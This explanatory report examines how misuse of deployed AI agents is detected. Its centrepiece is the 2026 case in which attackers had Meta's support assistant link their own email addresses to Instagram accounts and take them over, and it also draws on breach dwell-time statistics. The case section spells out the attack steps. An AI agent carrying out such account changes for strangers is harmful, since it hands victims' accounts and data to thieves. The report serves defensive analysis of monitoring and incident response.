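# How misuse of deployed AI agents comes to light: famous victims, ordinary victims and monitoring

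## What does it mean to detect the misuse of an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. It can send a password-reset link, edit a customer's record or run code, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Companies now use agents in customer support, software development and office administration. An agent that can change an account for its owner may also change it for a thief. The best-known case of 2026, in which outsiders used a Meta support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, suggests the hypothesis that companies discover misuse when it reaches someone famous, after it has been harming ordinary people for months. Testing this hypothesis requires some terms, mostly from computer security.

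### Agents, operators and developers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a more technical definition. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software", the code that equips the model with tools. The request covers systems whose actions make persistent changes outside the system and excludes chatbots not set up to act on their own.

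When a customer loses a password, a chatbot can explain where to find the reset page, but the customer still has to go there and pass any checks. With an agent, the customer types a request, the model selects the reset tool and fills in an email address, and the surrounding software sends the link. Someone who lies to the chatbot gets a wrong answer on their own screen, while someone who lies to the agent may get into a stranger's account. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) draws the same contrast between a bad answer and a bad action in its reply to NIST.

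Agents also make failures harder to understand afterwards. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point out that an agent pursues a goal over many steps, so an incident spans a sequence of model outputs, tool calls and memory accesses. Each component may work as its makers expected while their interaction causes the harm, so a reviewer who looks at one step at a time may find nothing wrong.

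An agent's operator deploys it and sets its permissions, while the developer makes the underlying model. Sometimes one company does both. Misuse means using an agent, as an outsider or through a flaw, to do something its operator did not authorise. This includes talking a model into breaking its instructions and exploiting a missing check in the code around the model.

### Incidents and vulnerabilities

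A vulnerability is a flaw that could allow harm, and an incident is an event in which harm occurred. A reset tool that doesn't compare the address a customer types with the address on file has a vulnerability from the day it goes live. An incident occurs when a stranger uses the tool to take over somebody's account. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST guide to handling security incidents, uses a broader definition from a US statute that also includes events that put a system in imminent danger. The narrower definition works better for a question about victims because a near miss has no victims.

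A researcher who finds the missing comparison before any thief does has found a vulnerability but hasn't detected misuse, because none has happened yet. If the same report arrived after a month of thefts, it could end an incident that nobody had noticed. But the operator will learn of those thefts only if it checks its records to see whether anyone exploited the flaw before the report.

The older definition also fits agents poorly because the statute covers events "without lawful authority", and Anthropic argues that an agent can do damage while acting within its permissions. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a certain person, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes all that fit either. This is an accident with no attacker, and at most a borderline case of misuse, but the same problem applies to deliberate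 theft. Anthropic observes that existing guidance on detection focuses mainly on unauthorised access, stolen credentials and odd network traffic. An agent whose job is to send reset links may show none of these signs when it sends one to the wrong person.

### Detection, surfacing and dwell time

Suppose a parcel company deploys an agent that can change delivery addresses. On 3 March a thief finds a prompt that makes it redirect other people's parcels. Customers complain, and the help desk treats each complaint as a lost parcel. On 24 March an analyst at the company notices that forty parcels have been redirected to the same garage and switches the agent off. A newspaper runs the story on 12 April.

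Detection is the moment when someone able to stop the misuse learns of it, which here is 24 March. Surfacing is the moment when the public learns of it, here 12 April. The dwell time is the period from the start of the intrusion to its detection, here 21 days. Surfacing can also come before detection, as it would have if a customer's angry post had reached the newspaper by 15 March while the analyst remained unaware until the 24th. The dwell time would still have been 21 days.

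The complaints in this example do not count as detection, even though the company had them on file well before 24 March, because nobody who read one knew it was evidence of misuse.

Nelson and colleagues describe detection as ending when staff, having analysed suspicious events, formally declare an incident because the events meet criteria the organisation set in advance. A company's official date of discovery may be later than the first suspicion inside it, and outsiders can seldom check. In the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the entry for the Instagram takeovers gives 17 April 2026 as the date of the breach and 31 May, 44 days later, as the date of discovery. The published form has no field for who made the discovery.

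### Who can notice, and what they can see

That missing item is the detection source, meaning whoever first noticed the misuse. There are seven possible sources, and each has a different view of the same events.

| Detection source | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Logs of conversations and tool calls, account records, complaints | Whether a permitted action served the right person, unless someone compares records |
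| Developer, if separate | Text going into and out of the model, often for many operators | What happened to the account afterwards |
| Target: an outside organisation that the misused agent attacks | Hostile traffic reaching its own systems | Who is directing the agent, and whom else it attacks |
| Outside researcher | The flaw, by testing for it | Whether anyone has already exploited it |
| Victim | A lost account or a missing parcel | That an agent was involved, and that others have the same loss |
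| Press | Whatever victims, researchers or attackers show to reporters | Cases that nobody brings to them |
| Attacker | The start date, the method and every victim | Whether anyone is watching |

Of everyone who would want to stop the misuse, the operator has, in theory, the best view of it. Every action passes through the software around the model, which Anthropic calls the natural place for logging. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, say that logs sufficient to reconstruct an incident would have to include the messages, the material in the model's context throughout the run, the tools it actually used as opposed to those it could have used, and the identity under which it made each call.

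An agent's logs can record misuse without anyone recognising it. A log entry showing that the agent sent a link to a certain address looks the same whether the address belongs to the owner or to a thief, and a reader can tell which only by comparing it with the address on file. Pustozerova and colleagues treat automatic detection of agent incidents as an open research problem. They also warn that the six months for which EU law requires logs to be kept may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up slowly.

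When the developer and operator are separate, the developer sees the model's traffic but little of what results from it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST review of workshops and published research, cites earlier work finding that developers do not know how others use their models unless the operator monitors that use and passes the information on. Privacy commitments to business customers can prevent this sharing. However, Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider can sometimes spot malicious activity sooner than its customers do, because it can compare events across all of them. A developer whose model runs the agents of a hundred shops may likewise spot misuse sooner than any single shop, if it monitors activity across them.

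The table includes attackers because security firms count them among those who bring break-ins to light. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on break-ins the firm investigates, sorts discoveries by whether the organisation found the break-in itself, an outside party found it or the attacker announced it. Attackers often announce a break-in when they want a ransom. Those who steal accounts to resell them have good reason to keep quiet, unlike those who deface accounts for show.

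This report divides victims into ordinary and prominent by the route their complaints take. An ordinary victim can reach the operator only through the usual support channels. NAAG (2024), the association of US state attorneys general, quoted one in a letter to Meta about account takeovers. The owner of a blocked Instagram business account wrote that the company "categorically does not respond to letters". A prominent victim is a person or organisation whose public complaint or visible harm reaches journalists or the operator's staff without passing through support. Fame is the most common way to have such a route, but a shopkeeper with a friend on the operator's security team also counts as a prominent victim.

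### Why the later steps wait for detection

Security teams think of their work as a cycle of preparing, detecting, containing, recovering and learning. Respondents to NIST's request for information widely agreed that such basic practices still apply to agents but need adapting (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*).

NIST's 2012 guide presented incident response as a cycle of four phases, with the lessons at the end. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were then relatively rare and that teams usually finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so their 2025 revision advises organisations to learn throughout. It also rearranges the work under six headings: Govern, Identify and Protect for preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover for the response itself.

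At the parcel company, preparation means limiting what the agent may do, keeping logs and deciding who may switch it off. Detection happens when the analyst discovers the misuse. Staff contain the incident by disabling the tool so that no more parcels go astray, then remove the flaw. Recovery means restoring the customers' addresses and checking that the repaired tool works before it goes back into service. Staff use the lessons in the next round of preparation.

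Of these steps, only preparation helps before a theft is detected. A cap on redirections limits the loss even if nobody has noticed the theft, but containment, recovery and learning from the incident have to wait until someone does. Nelson and colleagues define Respond as action on a "detected" incident, and it begins when an incident is declared. Automatic containment also depends on detection, since software must flag a suspicious process before quarantining it. How long the harm lasts can therefore depend almost entirely on the dwell time. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reports that the company disabled the support tool on the day it identified the exploitation. By Meta's dates, the takeovers had been going on for six weeks.

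Nelson and colleagues note that the signs of an incident may be more obvious later in an attack, when the damage may also be much larger. An operator that waits for a sign as obvious as a defaced celebrity account may therefore act too late to prevent much of the harm. They also warn that a superficial search for further targets can let an incident continue on those targets without the organisation's knowledge. If the operator restores the celebrity's account and looks no further, it helps only one victim and may leave others exposed.

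### Three claims in one

The hypothesis about famous victims has three parts: (a) prominent victims are the usual source of detection, (b) ordinary victims were harmed earlier, and (c) the gap lasts months. Evidence can support one part and undermine another. For example, if an operator's own monitoring found a theft after five months, that would fit (b) and (c) but count against (a).

The evidence for (a) would be a timeline showing that the operator acted because of a prominent victim's complaint or visible harm, and a set of cases in which misuse was discovered this way more often than any other. Cases in which an operator's alarm, a developer, a researcher or many complaints from ordinary victims revealed the misuse first count against it. Matching dates are weak support, since an operator may already have been investigating when the famous victim's account was compromised.

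Claim (a) could also become true by definition. If every victim who reaches staff outside the support queue counts as prominent, then prominent victims will seem to be behind almost every discovery that began with a victim. The test has to define prominence by what the person had before the incident, such as a large audience, a press office or a contact inside the company.

Public records also bias the count. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters between a harm and an entry in a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive and reach a person who reports it, and the database must pick up the report and find it within scope. Dramatic harm to well-resourced, vocal, English-speaking victims passes these filters most easily. Prominent victims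 could fill such a database even if operators' own alarms caught most misuse, because an operator that quietly stops a theft may leave no public record. Better evidence comes from operators' own logs and from notices that the law requires whether or not an incident attracts publicity.

Checking statement (b) requires the date each victim was harmed. The statement is false if the prominent victims came first, if everyone was hit at once, or if there were no ordinary victims. In a mass attack, it is almost certain to be true. Suppose 10 of 10,000 victims are prominent and the attacker takes them in random order. The chance that the first victim is prominent is 0.1%, and the first prominent victim comes, on average, at position (10,000 + 1) / (10 + 1), or about 909th. About 900 ordinary people would lose their accounts before then, even if no one had ignored them. To assess the operator, we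 need to know how many of them complained and how long before detection they did so.

For (c), the relevant gap is the time from the first harm to an ordinary victim until detection. "Months" literally means at least two, or about 60 days, and because the claim is about what usually happens, the fair test is the median gap over many incidents. A median of days or a few weeks would refute the claim. The gap in the Instagram case was 44 days, which is less than 60. Errors mostly make the measured median too short, because missing or expired logs can hide the earliest thefts, and incidents that nobody ever detects have no measured gap to include.

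## What happened when Meta's support assistant gave away Instagram accounts?

In the months before the takeovers, Meta promoted AI as a remedy for locked and stolen accounts. It previewed a support assistant in December 2025 in an announcement titled *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). Meta also reported there that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% worldwide in a year, and that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30% in relative terms.

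Meta began rolling out the assistant more widely on 19 March (Meta, 2026). The assistant could report scams, change profile settings and reset passwords, and it typically replied in under five seconds. At first it could do these things only on Facebook, with Instagram to follow. But Meta had also started using it to help people who couldn't log in to Facebook or Instagram, in "select cases" in the US and Canada. These people are hard to help safely because they can't prove who they are in the usual way, by logging in.

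In its letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta says the tool that failed was High Touch Support, an AI-assisted recovery system for locked-out Instagram users. Journalists called it the support assistant, and Meta doesn't explain in the letter how the two relate. The tool probably covered only some accounts. In *Meta's AI support feature allows Instagram accounts to be stolen*, parable (2026), a pseudonymous user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, wrote that Meta appeared to be testing it on a percentage of accounts and that owners couldn't opt out.

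### The missing comparison

*Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), an article on the news site TechCrunch, described a video of a takeover. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be in the target's area and avoid Instagram's automated protections. The attacker then asked the assistant to add a new email address to the target's account. The assistant sent a code to that address, the attacker typed the code into the chat, and a button for resetting the password appeared. TechCrunch checked the attacker's mailbox, which was open to the public, and confirmed that the code had arrived.

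Entering the code proved only that the person in the chat could read the mailbox they had just named, which an attacker could do by naming their own. It didn't prove that the mailbox belonged to the account's owner. Meta blames "a bug in a separate code path", a part of the software outside the assistant that should have compared the new address with the one on file and rejected the request if they differed. Because of the bug, the system sent the reset link to the stranger's address. A working authorisation check at this point would have stopped the attack however the attacker phrased the request.

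According to Meta's letter, an attacker could log in with the new password only if the account's owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. This requires a second proof at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reports that the hackers who released a video of the method on the messaging app Telegram also said it failed on accounts with two-factor authentication.

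Other reports conflict with this. Quartz wrote that the flaw let attackers bypass two-factor authentication, and some victims said they had lost protected accounts. Password resets may explain part of the disagreement. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* points out that attackers could request resets even on protected accounts, so an owner could find their password changed even though the thief never got in. Something like this may have happened to parable, who had two-factor authentication, received about 100 reset emails and recovered the account with its username unchanged. It would not explain a protected account losing its username.

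### From the rollout to the notices

The 44-day period in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's entry starts on 17 April, but the flaw may be older. An early press report on the method, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, described videos and screenshots that had circulated on Telegram for several days. Quartz, drawing on 404 Media's reporting, dates talk of the flaw on Telegram back to March, the month of the rollout. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, also relied on 404 Media and wrote that the vulnerability had existed for several months. Krebs on Security dates the spread of the instructions to 31 May, and parable knew only that the flaw had been around for "at least a few days". These accounts could all be right if a small group knew the method first and it reached the larger channels only at the end of May.

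The start date matters for the claim that ordinary victims go unseen for months. If thieves were already using the method on 19 March, the dwell time was 73 days rather than 44, long enough to pass the 60-day test. But the evidence for an earlier start is thin. Hackers may discuss a flaw for weeks before anyone exploits it, and no published report includes a dated takeover from March. In a comment under the Krebs article, an anonymous reader described losing a prominent Instagram name about three months earlier in a "similar manner", despite paying $200 a month for "exclusive support". Thieves had other ways to steal accounts at the time, so the comment doesn't prove that they were already using this one.

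The later dates are more certain. According to The Express Tribune (2026), unusual posts on the Obama White House account revealed that break-in on Sunday 31 May, and Meta gives the same date for its own discovery. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* covers the later dispute over whether the fix had worked. The newsletter this week in security made the number of victims public in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, an article about the Maine filing. Meta told Maine that it would notify users on 19 June, but its sample letter on file in California, *Notice of security incident* (2026), is dated a week earlier.

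| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March | Telegram users discuss the flaw | 404 Media, as reported by Quartz |
| 19 March | Meta rolls out the support assistant | Meta |
| 17 April | First recorded breach | Office of the Maine Attorney General |
| 31 May | Instructions spread on Telegram | Krebs on Security |
| 31 May | Meta discovers the exploitation, disables the tool and cancels outstanding reset links | Meta |
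| 1 June | News sites report the method, and Meta announces that it has resolved the issue | Franceschi-Bicchierai |
| 2 June | More users report losing their accounts | The Next Web |
| 5 June | Meta writes to attorneys general and reports 20,225 people affected | this week in security |
| 12 June | Date on the sample notice to users | Meta |
| 19 June | Planned date for notifying users | Office of the Maine Attorney General |

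### Whose accounts the attackers took

Four prominent victims appear in most of the coverage: the Obama White House, whose account had been inactive since 2017; John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force; the beauty retailer Sephora; and Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta. Hackers put pro-Iranian images and messages on the White House and Space Force accounts, and the Telegram account that released the video also linked to screenshots of the defacements.

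The Next Web reports that Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama White House account, the most famous case, but denied that the attackers had used the support assistant. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, also denied that the accounts of world leaders had been targets, according to CPO Magazine. Even if Meta is right, the defacement could have contributed to the discovery by making staff look into Instagram takeovers that weekend.

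Other thieves wanted the usernames. Instagram's earliest users claimed short names, and collectors now pay thousands of dollars for some of them. The Next Web found common first names and country names among the stolen usernames for sale. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers boasted of taking names with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars, though they had reason to inflate the figure because they were selling the names.

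Someone who registered a common first name in Instagram's early days and has 200 followers owns a valuable handle but can't reach Meta any more easily than other users, and so is an ordinary victim if it is stolen. A few owners of short names have better connections. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that Esther Crawford, a product director at Meta, claims to have lost a five-letter handle. If the claim is true, Crawford would be a prominent victim because of that job.

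parable put the number of hijacked high-value accounts at more than 100. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would be a small fraction of the 20,225 people in the Maine filing, and nobody has explained publicly who the rest were or what the attackers wanted from them.

Some ordinary victims did complain in public. Franceschi-Bicchierai found several on Reddit and X over the last weekend of May. One user, replying to parable's warning, said that the attackers had ended all open sessions and changed the password without the owner getting any email, text or notification, and that the owner then regained and lost the account several times. Victims told 404 Media that they could not escalate the problem to a human. Another victim, quoted by CPO Magazine, spent six hours trying to reach a person while Meta's support AI supplied four broken links.

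These complaints show how hard it was to get help, but the ones that can be dated come from the last weekend or later, so they don't establish that ordinary victims had been complaining since April while nobody at Meta understood what the complaints meant. Meta's support records might show that, but the company has not released them.

### How many victims, and when

The figure of 20,225 is an upper bound on the number of accounts taken over. In Nebraska, Meta counted 37 users whose passwords were reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and who had probably lost control of their accounts to an unauthorised person. It calls this number an upper bound because some of the logins may have come from the real owners, and an owner with a new address leaves much the same record as a thief. The Maine total presumably follows the same method. When this week in security wrote that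 Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people, it wrongly presented the figure as a minimum.

However, the figure of 20,225 is an upper bound only for the group Meta chose to count. The New York Times reported that about 34,000 users were affected, of whom roughly 20,000 had their accounts compromised, according to a summary in Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). The other roughly 14,000 may include people whose two-factor authentication kept the thief out after a reset. But Android Authority also writes that thousands beyond the 20,000 had their usernames changed or temporarily lost control of their profiles. That is harder to reconcile with the upper bound, and the public filings don't resolve the discrepancy.

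Many of the victims appear to have lived outside the United States, although ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) places them all there. The Maine form requires the total number of people affected and doesn't limit it to Americans. Meta counted 30 victims in Maine, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants, and 37 in Nebraska, which has about 2 million, or roughly 2 per 100,000 in each state. At that rate, the whole country would have about 6,700 victims, a third of the total. Two small states are a poor sample, and thieves may have preferred targets in big cities, but the gap between 6,700 and 20,225 is large.

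Meta's filings don't include daily counts. The 20,225 takeovers over 44 days average about 460 a day, but the actual pace could have varied widely. If it was steady, half the victims lost their accounts at least 22 days before Meta noticed. If 90% of the takeovers happened in the last three days, after the instructions had spread, the first 41 days would account for only about 2,000 victims, or 49 a day, and most victims would have lost their accounts no more than three days before Meta noticed. Most of the thefts could also have happened early, in April.

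The earliest recorded victim therefore waited 44 days, but the typical victim's wait is unknown. A late surge would fit the timing of the Telegram posts and the public complaints. It would also make the case much weaker evidence of long neglect, since 49 fraudulent resets a day are harder to detect among normal traffic than 460.

### What led Meta to discover it?

Meta says it "discovered" the vulnerability on 31 May but doesn't say how. The company could have learned of it from the defaced accounts, security researchers, the Telegram posts, ordinary users' complaints or its own monitoring. Most of these signs appeared during the same weekend, so their dates can't show which one alerted Meta.

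IBTimes UK's *A Single Chatbot Request Was All It Took* comes closest to explaining how Meta learned of the misuse. It reports that Meta acknowledged the breaches on Monday and said it had deployed a fix after security experts flagged the vulnerability. Engadget also reports that numerous researchers warned about the problem on X over the weekend. If these accounts are right, outside researchers detected the misuse, and the case counts against the idea that famous victims reveal it. But the IBTimes UK explanation is a journalist's paraphrase, and Stone's quoted statements say only that Meta had resolved the issue and was securing accounts.

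Wong's case adds a complication, because Wong is both a prominent victim and a security researcher. Franceschi-Bicchierai reports that Stone announced the fix in replies to Wong's post and others, so Wong's complaint reached Meta's communications staff without going through the support queue. But the engineers may not have learned of the flaw that way, since they had disabled the tool the day before.

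parable's warning urged any Meta employees reading it to switch the feature off. Judging by the replies, parable posted it on 31 May or 1 June, while the flaw could still be exploited. parable also suggested that Meta could find the victims afterwards by searching its records for accounts that the AI had "recovered" and whose usernames had changed shortly after. The same search could in principle have found some of the thefts in April.

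Meta was already testing software to recognise this kind of pattern. Its March announcement described an AI system that had prevented a takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits, a combination that suggested a threat. The attackers used a VPN to hide the first of these signs, but they still changed the password and sometimes the username. Meta planned to deploy such systems over several years, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It has not disclosed whether one was monitoring Instagram recoveries in April, so it is unclear whether a system missed the attacks or none was in place.

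Staff cuts may have left fewer people looking for abuse, though nobody has shown that this delayed the discovery. Android Authority notes that Meta had recently laid off more than 8,000 employees and moved another 7,000 to AI projects, and mentions unconfirmed reports that Instagram's trust and safety division had shrunk by 60%.

### Did the tool function "as intended"?

Meta told the attorneys general that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that the fault was in the separate code path. Critics object to how much Meta allowed the tool to do. The Next Web argues that Meta gave the assistant powers that had previously required a human, without the identity checks that human agents would routinely have made. Inside Retail reports that cybersecurity experts interviewed by Reuters criticised technology companies for giving AI systems sweeping authority over account recovery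 while people can still manipulate them. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, made a similar point to Krebs on Security, comparing AI bots to human support staff whom fraudsters talk into granting access.

The attackers barely had to persuade the assistant. The request that 404 Media quotes begins "Just link my new email address", gives the username and promises to send the code. A real owner who had changed email provider might type the same thing. The message contains no argument, false emergency or attempt to make the model ignore its instructions, so a more cautious model would have had little to detect. Meta's explanation, that a bug was responsible, fits these facts better than manipulation does, and the same bug behind an ordinary web form would also have let attackers take accounts.

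Meta's explanation doesn't answer the objection about permissions. Meta calls the conversational part "the tool" and treats the comparison of addresses as separate, but it deployed both and customers used them together. If the assistant was meant to pass on whatever address a stranger typed, every account without two-factor authentication depended on one check elsewhere in the software. Meta deployed the assistant without making sure that check worked. It could have prevented the assistant from using new addresses until it had tested the check.

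Critics who compare the assistant with human agents are a little generous to the humans. The Next Web mentions that thieves used to steal usernames by bribing telephone company employees to transfer a victim's number, and Goldin says that support staff fall for tricks too. Still, a thief who relies on people has to deceive or bribe them repeatedly, while this flaw worked at any hour for anyone who knew the steps.

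### After the shutdown

Stone announced on 1 June that Meta had fixed the issue. By then the company had switched off the tool and cancelled the links it had issued, but it had not yet fixed the bug. In its letter of 5 June, Meta promised to fix the authentication check before relaunching the tool. The sample notice of 12 June was the first of its filings to describe the bug itself as fixed.

This may partly explain why people doubted the announcement. On 2 June more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. According to Android Authority, some said that Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button and that scripts could still reach the assistant behind it. Wong reported another password change on a main account and the loss of a second one, with a four-letter username, despite two-factor authentication.

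Some of these reports may not describe new attacks. Meta was forcing resets and asking security questions to secure accounts, and owners could have mistaken those messages for attacks. Others may have been discovering earlier thefts. People selling stolen names also had a reason to claim that their method still worked. None of these explanations fits Wong's second account well. Meta says that disabling the tool on 31 May removed the vulnerable path from production, which would rule out further takeovers by this route. No outsider has published a test that settles the dispute.

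Meta warned users that an intruder might also have entered any connected Facebook or Threads accounts. Intruders could access data including private messages, but Meta told the attorneys general that it didn't know what, if anything, they had looked at.

Meta paused the Instagram password-recovery experiment but kept its other AI support projects going, according to internal documents that the New York Times obtained and Android Authority summarised. Employees were already discussing how to handle similar breaches in future. Meta promised a comprehensive review of similar recovery systems across its platforms, but it doesn't appear to have published the results or a post-mortem explaining the six weeks. Its filings do not mention any earlier bug report about the flaw.

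Lawyers soon took an interest. ClassActionU's *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach*, a page from a site about class-action lawsuits, gives 31 May as the date of the breach, but that is the date it was discovered. Anyone relying on the page would conclude that Meta caught the attackers on their first day. State breach-notification laws had forced Meta to disclose the dates and the number of victims, but no lawsuit or regulator's inquiry seems to have become public so far.

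It is also unclear whether the recovery tool has returned. In September 2026 Meta was still advertising a support assistant that could reset passwords and help people regain access to their accounts. However, the product page is undated, and its description of help for logged-out users, starting with select cases in the US and Canada, is almost the same as in the March announcement. Meta may have left the old text in place.

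## How long do security breaches go unnoticed, and who notices them?

The Instagram takeovers went on for 44 days before Meta discovered them. Security firms have tracked for years how long intruders in company systems go unnoticed and who notices them first, which provides a baseline for comparison. Most of their figures cover ordinary hacking rather than the misuse of AI agents.

### Two weeks, by Mandiant's count

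Mandiant, which Google owns, based its M-Trends 2026 report on more than 500,000 hours of work on targeted attacks in 2025. The median dwell time, meaning how long an intrusion went unnoticed, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

Organisations found the first evidence of a breach themselves in 52% of cases, compared with 43% in 2024. An outside party, such as the police or another company, told them in 34% of cases, and the attacker told them in 14%.

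Organisations that found the intruder themselves did so in about 9 days, while those that heard from outside took a median of 25 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The 25-day figure probably includes cases where the attackers announced themselves. Help Net Security gives the equivalent figure for 2024 as 11 days, but *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) reports 26 days for that year when an outside party gave notice and 5 days when the attacker did, so the 11 days looks like a median for both groups together.

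In ransomware cases, where attackers lock or steal data and demand payment, organisations first heard of the breach from the attacker 44% of the time, found it themselves 41% of the time and heard from an outside party 15% of the time. But ransomware accounted for only 13% of Mandiant's investigations. Excluding those cases, the shares would be about 54% found by the organisation, 37% reported by an outside party and 10% revealed by the attacker, so ransomware does not explain why organisations find so many intrusions themselves.

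Some thieves demand money for stolen data without locking the victim's files. In September 2025 a group claiming to belong to the CL0P gang emailed customers of Oracle's business software, saying it had stolen their documents. Mandiant found evidence that attackers had been exploiting a flaw in the software since August.

Spies have no reason to send such an email. The median dwell time was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities to earn money for the regime. In several cases these workers stayed undetected for more than a year. Their employers give them accounts, so they don't need to break in, and much of their activity looks like normal work.

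Fake employees resemble a misused agent more closely than the average intruder does, because their employer gave them access, just as an operator gives an agent access. If the comparison holds, an operator that relies on its usual alarms might need months to notice misuse. Account thieves, unlike fake employees, lock out the owners, who then have a reason to complain.

### Ten years of shorter dwell times

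The median time that breaches went unnoticed in Mandiant's data fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 days in 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). It rose to 11 days in 2024, the first increase since the reports began in 2010 (Mandiant, 2025). It rose again in 2025, which Mandiant attributes largely to espionage and North Korean workers.

Better monitoring explains only part of the long decline in median dwell time. When an attacker announces a break-in after 5 days, the dwell time is short even if the victim's security team noticed nothing. The spread of ransomware could therefore have lowered the median without any improvement by defenders.

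Security teams also seem to have improved. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) uses a different sample from Mandiant's and shows a similar trend. Organisations' own teams and tools identified 33% of breaches in the 2023 edition, 42% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

### Six months, by IBM's count

IBM's estimate is far longer. The Ponemon Institute, which conducts the research for IBM, interviewed 3,558 security and business leaders at 602 organisations that had suffered a breach for the 2026 edition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average*. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the average time these organisations took as 183 days to identify the breach and another 64 to contain it. In healthcare, identification took 220 days, according to IBM's *2026 CODB Industry Deck Healthcare* (2026).

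IBM's average has also changed much less than Mandiant's median. It was 191 days in 2017, peaked at 212 in 2021 and fell to 181 in 2025 before rising slightly in 2026.

| | Mandiant | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Targeted attacks that the firm investigated in 2025 | 602 organisations with a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 |
| Method | Technical investigation | Interviews |
| Time to detection | Median of 14 days | Mean of 183 days |
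| Organisation noticed first | 52% | 50% (2025 edition) |
| Outside party noticed first | 34% | 31% (2025 edition) |
| Attacker announced it | 14% | 19% (2025 edition) |

The third large annual study, Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*, has a much bigger sample. The 2026 edition covers 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, of which 22,000 were confirmed breaches (Sivesind, *Verizon DBIR 2026*, 2026). Its main findings concern how attackers get in. Software flaws are the starting point of 31% of breaches, and 48% involve a third party, such as a supplier (Verizon, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026).

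Breaches that involve third parties can take longer to notice because a company usually can't see its supplier's logs and may have to wait for the supplier to tell it about a break-in. That fits IBM's 2025 figures, in which breaches that came through a supplier took 196 days to identify, longer than any other type. A shop that rents its AI support agent from another company could face the same delay.

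### Why 14 days and 183 days can both be true

Mandiant's and IBM's figures differ partly because Mandiant reports the median and IBM the mean. If five intrusions lasted 3, 9, 14, 40 and 200 days, the median would be the middle value, 14 days, but the mean would be about 53 days because the one long case pulls it up. IBM's figure would therefore be higher even if both had studied the same intrusions.

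This probably explains less of the gap between IBM's and Mandiant's figures than it seems to, because the median time to identification in IBM's sample is probably still many times Mandiant's 14 days. SecureWorld reports that IBM's breaches cost $4.32 million on average if they took less than 200 days to identify and contain, and $5.65 million if they took longer. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million. If this is a plain average of the same breaches, the share that took more than 200 days was (4.99 − 4.32) / (5.65 − 4.32), or about 50%, so the median breach took about 200 days from start to containment. Containment takes 64 days on average, so the median time to identification is probably more than 100 days.

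Mandiant and IBM also count different events. Mandiant starts counting when an attacker gets in. IBM includes accidents, for which the count has to start with the mistake, such as the day someone leaves a database open to the internet. *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026) attributes 23% of breaches to human error and 22% to IT failures. These accidents don't explain IBM's longer times, because in its 2025 figures organisations identified insider errors after 162 days and system errors after 167, both sooner than phishing attacks, which took 192.

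The remaining differences between Mandiant and Ponemon are which organisations they cover and how they collect dates. Mandiant's clients have called in specialist investigators, who reconstruct the start of the intrusion from technical evidence. These clients may be richer and better defended than most companies. Ponemon relies on what leaders say in interviews, and it leaves out very small and very large breaches. The breaches in its 2025 edition ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records.

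IBM's averages also vary surprisingly little with who discovers the breach. Security teams took 172 days to identify the breaches they found themselves, which implies about 190 days for all the others. Even breaches that attackers disclosed took more than 170 days on average, whereas Mandiant's 2024 median for such breaches was 5 days. A few very long cases could raise IBM's mean, but most extortionists have little reason to wait half a year before demanding money. For deliberate attacks, Mandiant's figures seem more believable, at least for the kind of organisation that hires Mandiant.

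### The breaches that nobody finds

All of these figures leave out breaches that nobody has detected, which makes dwell times look shorter than they are. In the example of five intrusions, the median was 14 days. Suppose there were also two intrusions that nobody ever noticed. They lasted longer than the other five, so the median of all seven is the fourth value, 40 days. With four undetected intrusions, the median of all nine is 200 days. The published figure would be 14 days in both cases, because investigators can only measure the five intrusions that were detected.

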